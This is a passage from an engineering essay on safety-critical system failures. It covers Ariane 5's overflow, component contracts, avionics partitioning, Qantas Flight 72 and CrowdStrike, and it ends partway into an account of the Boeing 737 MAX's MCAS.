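The unit's record on Ariane 4 was not enough evidence that it would work on Ariane 5. Furniss reported that it had flown on 57 successful launches, but the alignment function ran for only about 40 seconds of each flight, or 38 minutes in total. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) cites a requirement of 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure for a claim to safety integrity level 1, the lowest level in a common industrial standard. Even that much time on Ariane 4 would not have revealed the overflow because, as Ladkin notes in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), the inputs on Flight 501 had never occurred in the earlier use.

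Leveson goes further and argues that safe use in one environment gives no information about safety in another. That seems too strong for the unit as a whole. The Ariane 4 flights were reasonable evidence about, say, its electronics, to the extent that vibration and heat were similar on both rockets. But someone has to establish which conditions stayed the same, and that requires a description of the new ones.

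The missing trajectory is also central to a dispute over what kind of failure this was. The Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann argues that the software correctly did what engineers had asked of it, and that the storage for the result was too small. The number's maximum size depended on the physics of the flight, which a programmer does not control. He adds that if engineers had built the same conversion into a chip, the rocket would still have failed, and the Board would have called it a hardware error.

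Le Lann argues persuasively that the range should have come from someone responsible for the whole rocket, since only they could connect its trajectory to a variable inside one unit. He is less fair in claiming that the Board's recommendations are almost exclusively about software engineering. They include putting the trajectory in the specifications, testing the complete system, and giving someone clear authority over the partners' work.

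### Why the backup did not help

The specification required a unit to report the failure, save a record of it and shut down its processor after any exception. Restarting in flight was not feasible, because the unit could not easily work out the rocket's orientation again. The Board attributed this drastic response to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a component wears out or breaks in one unit, shutting that unit down is reasonable, because the other probably still works.

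Let *p* be the probability that a unit breaks at random during a flight. If the two units break independently of each other, the probability of losing both is

*p*²

With *p* = 1/1,000, this is one in a million. Now let *q* be the probability that the flight produces a value that the shared software cannot handle. Such a value stops both units at once, so the probability of losing both becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*²

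If *q* is 1/100, the result is just over one in a hundred, about 10,000 times worse. A third identical unit would reduce *p*² to *p*³ but leave *q* unchanged. For Ariane 5 on its normal trajectory, *q* was practically 1. When a single cause makes several redundant units fail, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

Le Lann concludes that engineers must either prove that the design has no such faults or use units with different designs. Using different designs gives only limited protection. Leveson cites her experiment with John Knight, in which independently written programs did not fail independently, and explains that different versions tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs. A second supplier working from the same Ariane specification would not have had the trajectory either. Redundancy also adds complexity. In a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its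 control software, all the software problems in flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions.

The Board preferred to change what a unit does after an error. It recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimates. This would probably have worked on Flight 501, because the number that overflowed had no use in flight. The recommendation is less clearly right when a unit is actually broken, because its estimates may be badly wrong and the flight computer needs a way to judge them. The Board also suggested confining an exception to the task that caused it, an idea related to partitioning, which a later section covers.

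### Tests without the real units

Ariane's engineers tested in stages, from single pieces of equipment up to the whole flight control system, and each stage was supposed to cover what the previous one could not. They tested the inertial unit rigorously under physical conditions, some harsher than any expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with the countdown and trajectory of an Ariane 5 flight. Such a test was possible on the ground, by turning the unit on a table and feeding it artificial accelerometer signals, and the Board concluded that it would have exposed the fault.

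The next opportunity came in closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, in which the flight computer's commands change the simulated motion of the rocket, and the new motion determines the next sensor readings. Engineers ran many of these with real equipment, and originally planned to include the real inertial units by feeding them simulated signals. In 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead, for four reasons:

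- They considered the units fully qualified by their own tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- They could simulate breakdowns with a model but not with real equipment.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made the two hard to connect.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed the purpose of a system test, which is to find out whether the whole system works for its particular job. It would have been better to accept less precise signals, since engineers could check the precision of the guidance separately by analysis. A model is also a poor way to discover unknown faults, because it contains only the behaviour that its makers thought to include. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, confirms that the simulations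 left out the alignment function. Engineers had simulated the Ariane 5 trajectory without the real unit, and their tests of the unit did not include that trajectory.

After the loss, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory of Flight 501, and it failed in the same way. The flight had been normal until the units shut down, so a test with the planned trajectory would very probably have produced the same failure.

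### Declaring what a device cannot do

The Board made 14 recommendations. The most immediate was to switch off the alignment function after lift-off and, more generally, to run only the software needed in flight. Its most useful idea for other projects is that the specification of every mission-critical device should state any operating restrictions that result from the way it was built. The Board believed this would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

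Ordinary requirements cannot convey such a limit, because they describe what the customer needs from the supplier. The limit of 32,767 came from a choice inside the unit, and the people planning Ariane 5's trajectory had no reason to know about it. In a declaration, the supplier gives them that information. For this unit, the supplier could have declared that the horizontal bias must stay between −32,768 and 32,767 while alignment is running, that the software does not check this, and that a value outside the range will shut down every unit with the same software. An engineer with the trajectory could then have calculated the highest value in the first 40 seconds of flight.

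Declaring the limits would have taken little work in this case, since the engineers had already identified the three unprotected variables and only had to pass the list on. But a supplier can declare only the limits it knows about, which is a serious difficulty for learned components because their developers often cannot state their limits. A list of limits is also useful only if someone compares it with each new use. The Board therefore asked the project to find all the implicit assumptions in its flight software about the values that equipment would supply, and to check them against the equipment's restrictions. It also wanted outside reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments, rather than confirm that someone had done the checks. The next section covers the dispute over whether formal contracts in the code would have prevented the loss.

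ESA and the French space agency, CNES, accepted all the recommendations. In its summary, ESA promised that equipment suppliers would explain how their units behave normally and after a fault, and that system engineers would explain how the rocket would use them. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) added that the programme's industrial architect would also become its "software architect". This addressed a problem that CNES's chairman, Alain Bensoussan, had summed up for Furniss as "We are all at fault". The partners had shared the important decisions, and none had clearly been responsible for checking the unit against the new rocket.

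## Contracts between components

The declaration of limits that the Inquiry Board wanted from Ariane's suppliers is half of what software engineers call a contract. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. Engineers can write both halves precisely enough for a program to check, and can calculate what follows when they join two components. Software engineers argued for years about whether a contract would have prevented the loss of Flight 501.

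### Design by contract

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed design by contract in the 1980s, along with Eiffel, a programming language that supports it directly. Programmers attach conditions, called assertions, to each routine (a piece of a program that other pieces can call), and the computer can test these conditions as the program runs. For example, a program that tracks the water in a tank might have a routine for adding a number of litres.

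| Condition | When it has to be true | Example for the tank | At fault if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | When a caller starts the routine | The amount is not negative and fits in the remaining space | The caller |
| Postcondition | When the routine finishes | The new level is the old level plus the amount | The routine |
| Invariant | Whenever no routine is working on the tank | The level is between zero and the tank's capacity | The tank's own code |

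If the precondition is false, the contract does not require the routine to do anything, even return an error message. The routine therefore need not repeat a check that the caller has already made. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, defend the Ariane engineers on this ground, arguing that programmers who have proved that a condition cannot occur are entitled not to check for it. Omitting the check saves processing time, but the program is then safe only where the proof still applies.

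A replacement for a component may require less (weaker preconditions) and guarantee more (stronger postconditions). Suppose a temperature sensor works from 0 to 100 degrees and is accurate to within 1 degree. An engineer can safely replace it with one that works from −20 to 150 degrees and is accurate to within half a degree. A sensor that is accurate to a tenth of a degree but works only above 10 degrees is not a safe replacement, because someone may rely on a reading at 5 degrees. This rule protects users when a part changes. On Ariane 5, an almost unchanged part was used in a new rocket, so the engineers needed to check whether the rocket met the part's old precondition.

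### Assume-guarantee contracts

A precondition applies at the moment of a call, but many components run continuously and react to each other. Westman and Nyberg (2018) describe how the European research project SPEEDS extended contracts from software to the design of whole systems. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) set out the mathematics for that project in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*. They wanted to address errors that surfaced late, during integration, partly because aircraft and car makers had started to buy entire subsystems from suppliers.

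In their model, a run is a complete history of every variable, such as all the pressures and valve positions during an hour of operation. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*) of sets of runs. *A* contains the runs in which the surroundings behave as assumed, and *G* contains those in which the component does what its supplier promised. The component *M* is also a set of runs, and it satisfies the contract if

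*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

This means that every run of the component that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Runs outside *A* need not meet *G*. The condition is equivalent to *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* is the set of all runs outside *A*. Benveniste and colleagues therefore replace *G* with *G* ∪ ¬*A* from the start, which simplifies the later formulas without changing which components satisfy the contract. Other writers call this the saturated form. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines an environment as valid if it satisfies *A*.

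A contract (*A*′, *G*′) refines (*A*, *G*) if

*A*′ ⊇ *A* and *G*′ ⊆ *G*

This is Meyer's replacement rule written with sets. The new component can replace the old one because it works in at least as many circumstances and has a narrower range of behaviour.

When engineers connect two components, the contract for the pair, in saturated form, is

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

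The pair must meet both guarantees, which explains the first line. The surroundings must meet both assumptions, except where one component already guarantees what the other assumes. Suppose a pressure sensor guarantees readings of at most 100, and a valve controller assumes such readings and a supply of electricity. A reading of 150 would violate the controller's assumption, but it would also violate the sensor's guarantee, so a working sensor cannot produce it. Because of the term ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂), the surroundings don't have to prevent such a reading, and the pair needs only electricity from outside.

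Benveniste and colleagues prove that if each component satisfies its own contract, the pair satisfies the combined contract. Separate teams can then work against their own contracts, and someone else can calculate what the whole system will do. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) extends the formula to any finite number of components and notes that the result is the strongest contract such a system is sure to satisfy. *Pacti* (2023) gives an equivalent formula for contracts that are not in saturated form.

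### Circular assumptions

Components often depend on each other in both directions. For example, two programs might send each other numbers, each under a contract guaranteeing that if the numbers it receives are at most 100, the numbers it sends are too. These contracts alone don't ensure that every number stays at or below 100, because each program's guarantee depends on the other's.

This reasoning is unsound. Suppose each program repeats the number it receives. The two programs can then pass 500 back and forth forever without violating their contracts, because the assumption behind each guarantee is false.

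Under the composition formula, the run in which both programs send 500 lies outside the combined assumption. Someone would therefore have to prevent that run, but nobody outside the pair controls those numbers. For two components that form a closed system, Benveniste and colleagues require every run in *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ to lie in both *A*₁ and *A*₂. The run in which both send 500 fails this requirement because it meets both guarantees (in saturated form) but neither assumption.

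Engineers can repair the argument by adding a starting point and an order in time. Let *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ be the numbers that the two programs send at step *t*. Each program now has to meet two conditions:

- Its first number is at most 100, whatever the other program does.
- If every number it has received up to step *t* is at most 100, the number it sends at step *t* + 1 is at most 100.

The first condition gives *p*₀ ≤ 100 and *q*₀ ≤ 100. If all the numbers up to step *t* are within the limit, the second condition implies that *p*ₜ₊₁ and *q*ₜ₊₁ are too. By induction, the limit holds at every step. The repair works because each guarantee now covers one more step than the assumption it depends on.

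This kind of induction supports promises that something bad will never happen, but not promises that something good will eventually happen. If two programs each have to send a message only after receiving one from the other, both can wait forever without violating their contracts.

### The Ariane conversion as a contract

The conversion that stopped Ariane 5's inertial units fits this scheme easily. Let *b* be the horizontal bias.

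- **Assumption:** *b* stays between −32,768 and 32,767 for as long as the alignment function runs.
- **Guarantee:** the software converts *b* to the correct integer, and the unit keeps sending flight data.

The rest of the rocket is the second component, and its trajectory determines how large *b* can get. The table uses the same illustrative peaks as the previous section.

| | Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 |
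|---|---|---|
| Highest value of *b* (illustrative) | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Is the unit's assumption true? | Yes | No |
| What the unit's guarantee covers | The whole flight | Nothing once *b* passes 32,767 |

The peaks are invented, but the Inquiry Board's findings support both answers.

The software satisfied this contract on both rockets, because Flight 501 fell outside *A*, where the contract requires nothing of the software. The failure appears only when the software's contract is composed with the rocket's. The rocket's trajectory allows *b* to reach 50,000, so the rocket does not guarantee the software's assumption. The combined contract still assumes that *b* stays below 32,768, which nobody outside the rocket could ensure. Adding the backup unit does not help, because composing a contract with an identical copy gives the same contract.

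All this comes down to comparing two numbers, but the unit's specification contained neither of them.

### Would a contract have saved Flight 501?

Jézéquel and Meyer rejected the usual explanations for the loss of Ariane 5. They saw no incompetence, and the analysis that justified leaving out the check had been correct for Ariane 4. They called the fault a "reuse specification error" because the code did not specify the limit on the horizontal bias. In their article, they write the missing precondition in Eiffel, requiring the horizontal bias to be no greater than a constant called Maximum_bias.

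They thought contracts would probably have avoided the crash. They doubted that the project would have left the checks on in flight, given the limits on processing time, but thought that tests with the checks on might have caught the error. Their main argument was that reviewers would have seen the precondition in the documentation and compared every use of the routine with it.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubted every step of this argument. He had worked on flight control software for aircraft such as the F-16 and F-22 since 1984. The Ariane engineers considered an overflow so unlikely that they might never have written the assertion. The supplier's reviewers did not have the Ariane 5 trajectory. A reviewer from the prime contractor could have obtained it, but might have been one of the people who had agreed to leave it out.

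The sample precondition is good evidence for Garlington's side, because Jézéquel and Meyer wrote it with hindsight and still got it wrong. It checks an integer, but the overflow happened while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the unit would have failed before reaching the check. It also has no lower limit. Choosing Maximum_bias is also harder than it looks if the software scales a value before storing it. In Garlington's example program, values from −25 to 25 fill the 16-bit range. A value of 30 would pass a check against 32,767, but after scaling it would become about 39,320 and overflow.

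Garlington argued that testing with assertions would not have helped much either, since the tests of the unit did not include the new trajectory. A test that did include it would have exposed the fault without assertions. He also warned against switching assertions off after testing, because the program that flies then differs from the one engineers tested. Its timing changes, and he had documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with checks on and incorrect code with checks off.

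Jézéquel later wrote that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, but that checking a component's specification before reusing it was necessary. Meyer (2000) likewise denied claiming that Eiffel by itself would have avoided the bug. Their views were then close to those of Dewar, an advocate of Ada, who did not object to precise interfaces but thought that almost any extra care, such as a systematic code review, could have prevented the crash.

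The weaker claim is well supported, but it applies equally to a list of limits in plain English. The argument for putting limits in code is that programmers are more likely to maintain them there. Ted Velkoff, who commented in the same exchange as Dewar, had written assertions by hand in a system with about 4,000 lines each of Ada and C++. He guessed that only 20% of programmers would do the same, and that another 60% would if tools did the tedious part. He called this "pure conjecture", and neither side had better evidence.

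Ladkin (1998) broadly agreed with Garlington's critique but reached a conclusion closer to Jézéquel and Meyer's by a different argument. He classified the fault as a requirements error and found it odd that Jézéquel and Meyer, after ruling out a design error, proposed a change to the design. But he agreed with them that engineers should state range assumptions explicitly, and he partly blamed the programming language. He favoured a language that forces programmers to write "no handler" wherever they leave out a check, so that safety examiners will see it. Since the Ariane partners had knowingly left three conversions unprotected, a visible marker would have helped only if someone thinking about the new trajectory had seen it.

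Le Lann thought someone responsible for the whole rocket should have supplied the range. He wanted system engineers to list every variable that depends on the surroundings and ask flight engineers for its range on Ariane 5. More ambitiously, he wanted them to prove before construction that correct modules would form a correct system, which in theory would make it unnecessary to test the interactions. Composition is meant to provide this kind of proof. His rule that an old design can be reused only if it solved a problem at least as demanding as the new one is close to refinement. Le Lann cited uses of his method in avionics and nuclear safety systems, but he acknowledged that such methods were recent. A proof would also have covered only the flight conditions that someone had described.

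These positions are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. The fatal assumption fits in a line of code, as Jézéquel and Meyer said, and writing it down might have saved the rocket. They went too far in saying it probably would have, because Garlington was right that the line would have been useless to anyone who didn't have the trajectory. Le Lann's proposal addresses that more basic omission by making someone responsible for obtaining the range of values.

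### The CrowdStrike outage

A more recent failure shows the value of contracts more clearly. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, traced the crashes to a mismatch between two numbers.

CrowdStrike's software looks for attacks by comparing activity on a computer with rules that the company sends out in frequent small files. For one type of rule, the definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on the computer supplied only 20 values. This was harmless for months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never read it. The July update contained the first rule that needed a particular value there. The software read past the end of the list of 20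 values, and because it was running in the innermost part of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike checked its files before release, but the checking program also expected 21 values, and earlier tests had used rules that left the last field open. In contract terms, the component that applied the rules assumed that the list of values would extend at least to the highest field it had to read, but the component that supplied the values sent a shorter list. Unlike in the Ariane case, a single company had both the number of values expected and the number supplied, and could compare them without knowing anything about the outside world. A compiler could have made this comparison before release. After the outage, CrowdStrike added such a check and another that tests the length of the list while the software is running.

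### Unstated conditions and unsafe responses

A contract covers only the conditions someone has stated. In the model of Benveniste and colleagues, a run records only the variables the engineers have named. If nobody lists vibration, or the number of thruster firings a navigation team can handle, no calculation will reveal a conflict over it.

A supplier can also make a contract easy to satisfy by narrowing the assumption. If the assumption can never be true, every component satisfies the contract, including a broken one. Customers therefore have to read the assumption as critically as the guarantee and check whether their own system will meet it.

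Software that checks a condition at run time also needs something safe to do when the check fails. If Ariane's software had checked the precondition in flight, the failed check would also have raised an exception, and the inertial units would still have shut down, leaving the rocket without the guidance it needed. CrowdStrike's software, by contrast, can ignore a faulty rule and leave the computer running, though it would then miss some attacks.

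Engineers can specify the response in a second contract. Benveniste and colleagues give the example of a control unit with a monitoring unit behind it. Under the first contract, the system's output is correct as long as the control unit works. Under the second, the system never produces an output while a certain input is off, as long as the monitoring unit works. Together, the contracts assume only that the two units do not fail at the same time.

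A second contract for Ariane could have required the inertial unit to keep sending flight data whatever the value of the horizontal bias, a number that had no use in flight. Such a contract is much harder to write for a number the rocket needs. As Garlington noted, the Board did not explain how a failing unit should calculate its best estimates. The answer depends on how much error the flight computer can tolerate, so the unit's supplier cannot work it out alone.

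## Partitioning and the containment of faults

A contract cannot stop a component that violates it from damaging others. After the loss of Ariane 5, the Inquiry Board suggested confining an error to the task that caused it. Aircraft designers do something similar with partitioning, which separates functions on shared hardware so that a faulty function cannot take memory or processor time from another. Partitioning does this well, but it does not protect a function that receives incorrect data in a valid format.

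### From separate computers to shared ones

Aircraft makers traditionally ran each function, such as the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust) or the flight management system, on its own computer. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, calls this a federated architecture. The computers exchanged some data but shared very little else, so a fault in one was unlikely to spread to the others. Using separate computers provided this protection without anyone having to design it.

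The boxes were expensive, however, because each needed space, power, cooling and maintenance, and critical functions needed several boxes in case one broke. A large airliner could have as many as 50 processors for its major functions. Even so, one broken processor could ground it, because processors assigned to other functions could not take over its work.

Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on a shared computer system, which can assign its processors to whichever functions need them. Rushby also hoped that IMA would allow a better division of the work. The old boundaries between functions contained faults well, but they made the aircraft harder to control. Thrust and pitch affect each other, but for largely historical reasons the autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch. In turbulence, the two systems could repeatedly disrupt each other. Rushby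 thought this division had also produced some of the complicated autopilot modes that confuse pilots.

When functions share a computer, they lose the natural protection of separate hardware. A faulty function can overwrite the others' memory, send commands to their devices, or keep the processor so busy that they never run. Regulators also demand more evidence for software whose failure would be more dangerous, so a minor program that could crash the autopilot would have to meet the autopilot's certification standard. Rushby points out that this discourages useful additions, such as continuous self-tests.

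### Rushby's standard

Rushby proposed a "Gold Standard" for partitioning. A partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all messages between partitions. Designers applying this standard look for resources that partitions share, because a fault could spread through any of them. Some shared resources are easy to overlook, such as a data bus connecting separate processors.

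But a supplier can't test a program on an imaginary computer. In *Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby credits the avionics company Rockwell Collins with the alternative standard that software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. A supplier can then test its program on the real computer with the other partitions empty, and expect the same results when they are full.

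Most functions need each other's data, so they cannot be completely unaffected by each other. In Rushby's slides, a component is *strictly protected* from another if nothing the other does can affect its operation, and *safely protected* if nothing the other does can affect its safety. A function that relies on another's data can at best be safely protected, and whether it is depends on how it uses the data.

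### Protecting memory and devices

Space partitioning protects memory and devices. Ordinary programs run in a restricted mode, where a circuit called the memory management unit checks or translates every address they use. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can change the tables this circuit uses. The kernel gives each partition its own region of memory, so if the flight management program tries to write into the autopilot's region, the hardware blocks it. When the kernel switches partitions, it saves the processor's working values and loads the next partition's values and memory table.

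Engineers can also add the checks to a program's own instructions. Rushby cites a version that slowed memory access by only 4%. But engineers then have to analyze every program separately, whereas they have to certify a kernel and its hardware only once.

Partitions exchange messages through buffers, areas of memory that one partition can write and another can read. Each pair needs its own buffer, since two senders sharing one could overwrite each other's data. The receiver must assume that the sender may write anything there at any time.

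Devices need protection too. Rushby attributes the loss of the Clementine spacecraft to a software fault that sent garbage over an unprotected bus, where a device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters. If several partitions need to command a device, he recommends a separate partition to manage it and check the commands.

### A fixed schedule

Time partitioning guarantees each function its share of the processor. ARINC 653, a standard for the interface between avionics programs and their operating system, uses a repeating schedule called a major frame. An illustrative frame of 100 milliseconds for three partitions could look like this:

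| Time in the frame | Partition |
|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Autopilot |
| 20–50 ms | Flight management |
| 50–70 ms | Autopilot |
| 70–90 ms | Maintenance messages |
| 90–100 ms | Spare |

The autopilot has two slots because it needs to run every 50 milliseconds.

Suppose the flight management program gets stuck in a loop at 35 milliseconds. Before starting the program, the kernel set a timer to go off at 50 milliseconds. When it goes off, the kernel takes back the processor, suspends the program and starts the autopilot on time. Without the timer, the autopilot and the maintenance program would never run again. The kernel can restart flight management at its next turn, which comes at 120 milliseconds, in the following frame. If it gets stuck again, the aircraft loses flight management, but the other two programs still get all their time.

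The timer is not enough if the stuck program has left a shared device unusable, which is another reason to let a separate partition manage the device. Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, can also disrupt the schedule. If a faulty device sends them constantly, the kernel uses up the current partition's time handling them, so Rushby recommends blocking interrupts meant for other partitions. A system can therefore follow ARINC 653 and still have weak partitioning, a caveat that Rapita Systems, an avionics testing company, also quotes.

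A fixed schedule also slows communication. If the autopilot sends flight management a request at 55 milliseconds, flight management cannot start on it until 120. The autopilot can read the reply at 150 milliseconds, 95 milliseconds after sending the request. It can't stop and wait, because a faulty flight management program might never reply. Rushby therefore wants programs to send a request, keep working and check for the reply later. He argues that such restrictions also make integration cheaper, because they prevent the unexpected interactions that cause parts that worked separately to fail when combined.

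### Who does what under DO-297

The main guidance on sharing out the work is RTCA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development Guidance and Certification Considerations* (2005), usually known as DO-297. RTCA is an American organisation that develops aviation standards. The three main roles have different duties:

- The **platform supplier** provides the shared computer and its basic software, shows that the partitioning works, and states the conditions for using it.
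- The **application supplier** writes a program for one function, states how much memory and time it needs, and shows that it works within those limits.
- The **integrator** assigns the memory, time slots and communication channels, and tests the whole system.

One company can take on several of these roles, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes in its circular on IMA.

This arrangement reveals some dependencies that would otherwise stay hidden. If a new version of the flight management program needs 35 milliseconds instead of 30, its supplier has to ask the integrator, who can take the extra 5 from the spare slot. But a time slot doesn't ensure that the program's output is correct, so the integrator also has to decide what the other functions do when that output is wrong.

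### Qantas Flight 72

A partitioned system delivers any message that its configuration allows, whether or not the content is true. Separate computers would also deliver a false message, so the system can meet Rushby's standard and still pass on dangerous data.

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight control computers pitched it nose-down. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The main account is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

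Three units supplied the flight control computers with data, including the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. One unit began sending brief wrong values, or spikes, marked as valid. It had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, so a receiver might read an altitude as an angle. The investigators could not establish why. The unit and the flight control computers were separate boxes, so this was not a failure of partitioning.

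The computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, they rejected its source for the rest of the flight. For most quantities they then used the median in their calculations, which kept out a single wrong value.

Airbus treated the angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft and sensor 1 was on the left. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change. If either sensor strayed too far from the median, the computers kept using the last good result for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next average without comparing it with the third sensor or limiting the change.

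This was reasonable for a single error. After 1.2 seconds, a brief spike would be over, and a lasting error would already have led the computers to reject the source. But the design could not handle a second spike that was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. In Airbus's simulation of the accident, sensor 1 gave 50.6 degrees at that moment and sensor 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

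The flight control computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. The simulation matched the recorded elevator movements if the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the waiting period. By then the limit on the rate of change, which was meant to keep out bad data, was working again. It prolonged the spike's effect by making the false angle fall only gradually after the spike ended. The nose-down command stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the pitch.

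Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again with a different flight control computer in charge. It used the same algorithm, so switching computers did not help. This was a common-mode failure, like the shutdown of Ariane 5's two inertial units.

The accident was the only known case in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Certification rules allowed failures this serious, but short of catastrophic, at up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design was within the permitted rate, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. Airbus had considered two sensors going wrong together, but its reviews, safety assessment and tests had missed the possibility of repeated spikes from one unit, which was a gap in the sense used in the first section. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

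Another Airbus incident may have involved corrupted data, but its cause is less clear. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly lost height, and some passengers went to hospital. Airbus said intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*. In November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told airlines to replace or modify one version of the elevator aileron computer before the next flight. EASA replaced that order in July 2026 with *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134*, which still calls a computer malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The directive does not explain how the malfunction could have moved the elevators, so the incident is not yet good evidence about partitioning or data checks.

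### Checks on incoming data

Rushby leaves sensor failures to the function that uses the sensor. The simplest check such a function can make is whether a value falls within a set range. The A330's computers switched off one of the stall protections if the angle of attack was outside the range of −10 to 30 degrees, but they checked only the combined value. The spike of 50.6 degrees passed this check because the average was 26. Checking each sensor before averaging would have caught that spike, but not the values of 16.9 degrees that the same unit also sent.

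A rate limit works on values that are plausible but change too quickly. Suppose a computer allows the angle to change by at most 5 degrees per second. A spike lasting 0.4 seconds can then move the angle by only 2 degrees. But the computer also takes 2 seconds to register a real change of 10 degrees, which may be too slow in a stall.

Values can also be too old. Rushby describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, in which the sender attaches a time until which each value remains accurate enough to use. If an oil temperature can change by at most 1% of its range per second, and the receiver needs it accurate to within 0.5%, a reading that starts out perfectly accurate stays usable for half a second. The sender usually has the best information about how quickly its quantity changes, and the receiver only has to check the time.

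**Voting** compares independent sources. If sensor 3 on Flight 72 also read about 2.3 degrees, the median was about 2.3, and using it would have excluded the spike. But Airbus had a good reason to avoid the median, because the two right-hand sensors could share an error. Three sources protect against one bad value only if the other two do not fail together.

Engineers can also limit what the receiver may do with its input. On Flight 72, one stall protection could move the elevators by about 4 degrees and the other by 6, and together they produced the 10-degree elevator movement in the first pitch-down. Below 500 feet, the first protection waited 2 seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected the source of any spike that lasted that long. The second did not operate at normal landing speeds. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the design flaw could have caused a worse accident.

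These limits helped even though nobody had predicted the repeated spikes, so they are especially useful against unknown faults. The software that runs an AI agent's tool calls can restrict its actions in a similar way. But tight limits also mean that a protection system can do less when the danger is real. Limiting each command is also not enough if the system can repeat the command, as MCAS could on the Boeing 737 MAX while relying on a single sensor.

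## The Boeing 737 MAX and assumptions about a sensor and pilots

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software in the flight control computers of the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. False readings from a single sensor triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The software worked as Boeing had designed it, but the design relied on false assumptions about the sensor and the pilots.

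The most detailed account of the design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, and the committee's Republican leaders called it partisan, as Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. Two less political sources support it on the main technical points. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, and *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

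### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011, Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response. It decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead. The engines of the previous model, the 737 NG, hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new ones higher and further forward. Tests then showed that the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high.

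A pilot should have to pull harder on the control column to raise the nose further, but the new engines weakened this resistance in tight turns at high speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the aircraft might not have met the FAA's handling requirements without a remedy.

MCAS restored the resistance by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally control the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer that move with the column. They turn the stabilizer, with switches on the control wheel, to "trim" the aircraft so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing. MCAS instead used it to change how heavy the column felt, which the reviewers considered a new use of a control surface, one the regulations had not anticipated. They thought a formal FAA analysis of it would probably have shown that the stabilizer could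 overpower the elevators.

### From one false reading to repeated commands

The 737 MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. A false reading led to repeated commands in five steps:

1. The sensor that MCAS was using gave an angle that was much too high.
2. The pilots retracted the wing flaps after take-off while flying by hand. MCAS could operate only with the flaps in and the autopilot off.
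3. MCAS turned the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second for nine or ten seconds, or about 2.5 degrees in all.
4. The pilots pressed their trim switches, which stopped MCAS and turned the stabilizer back.
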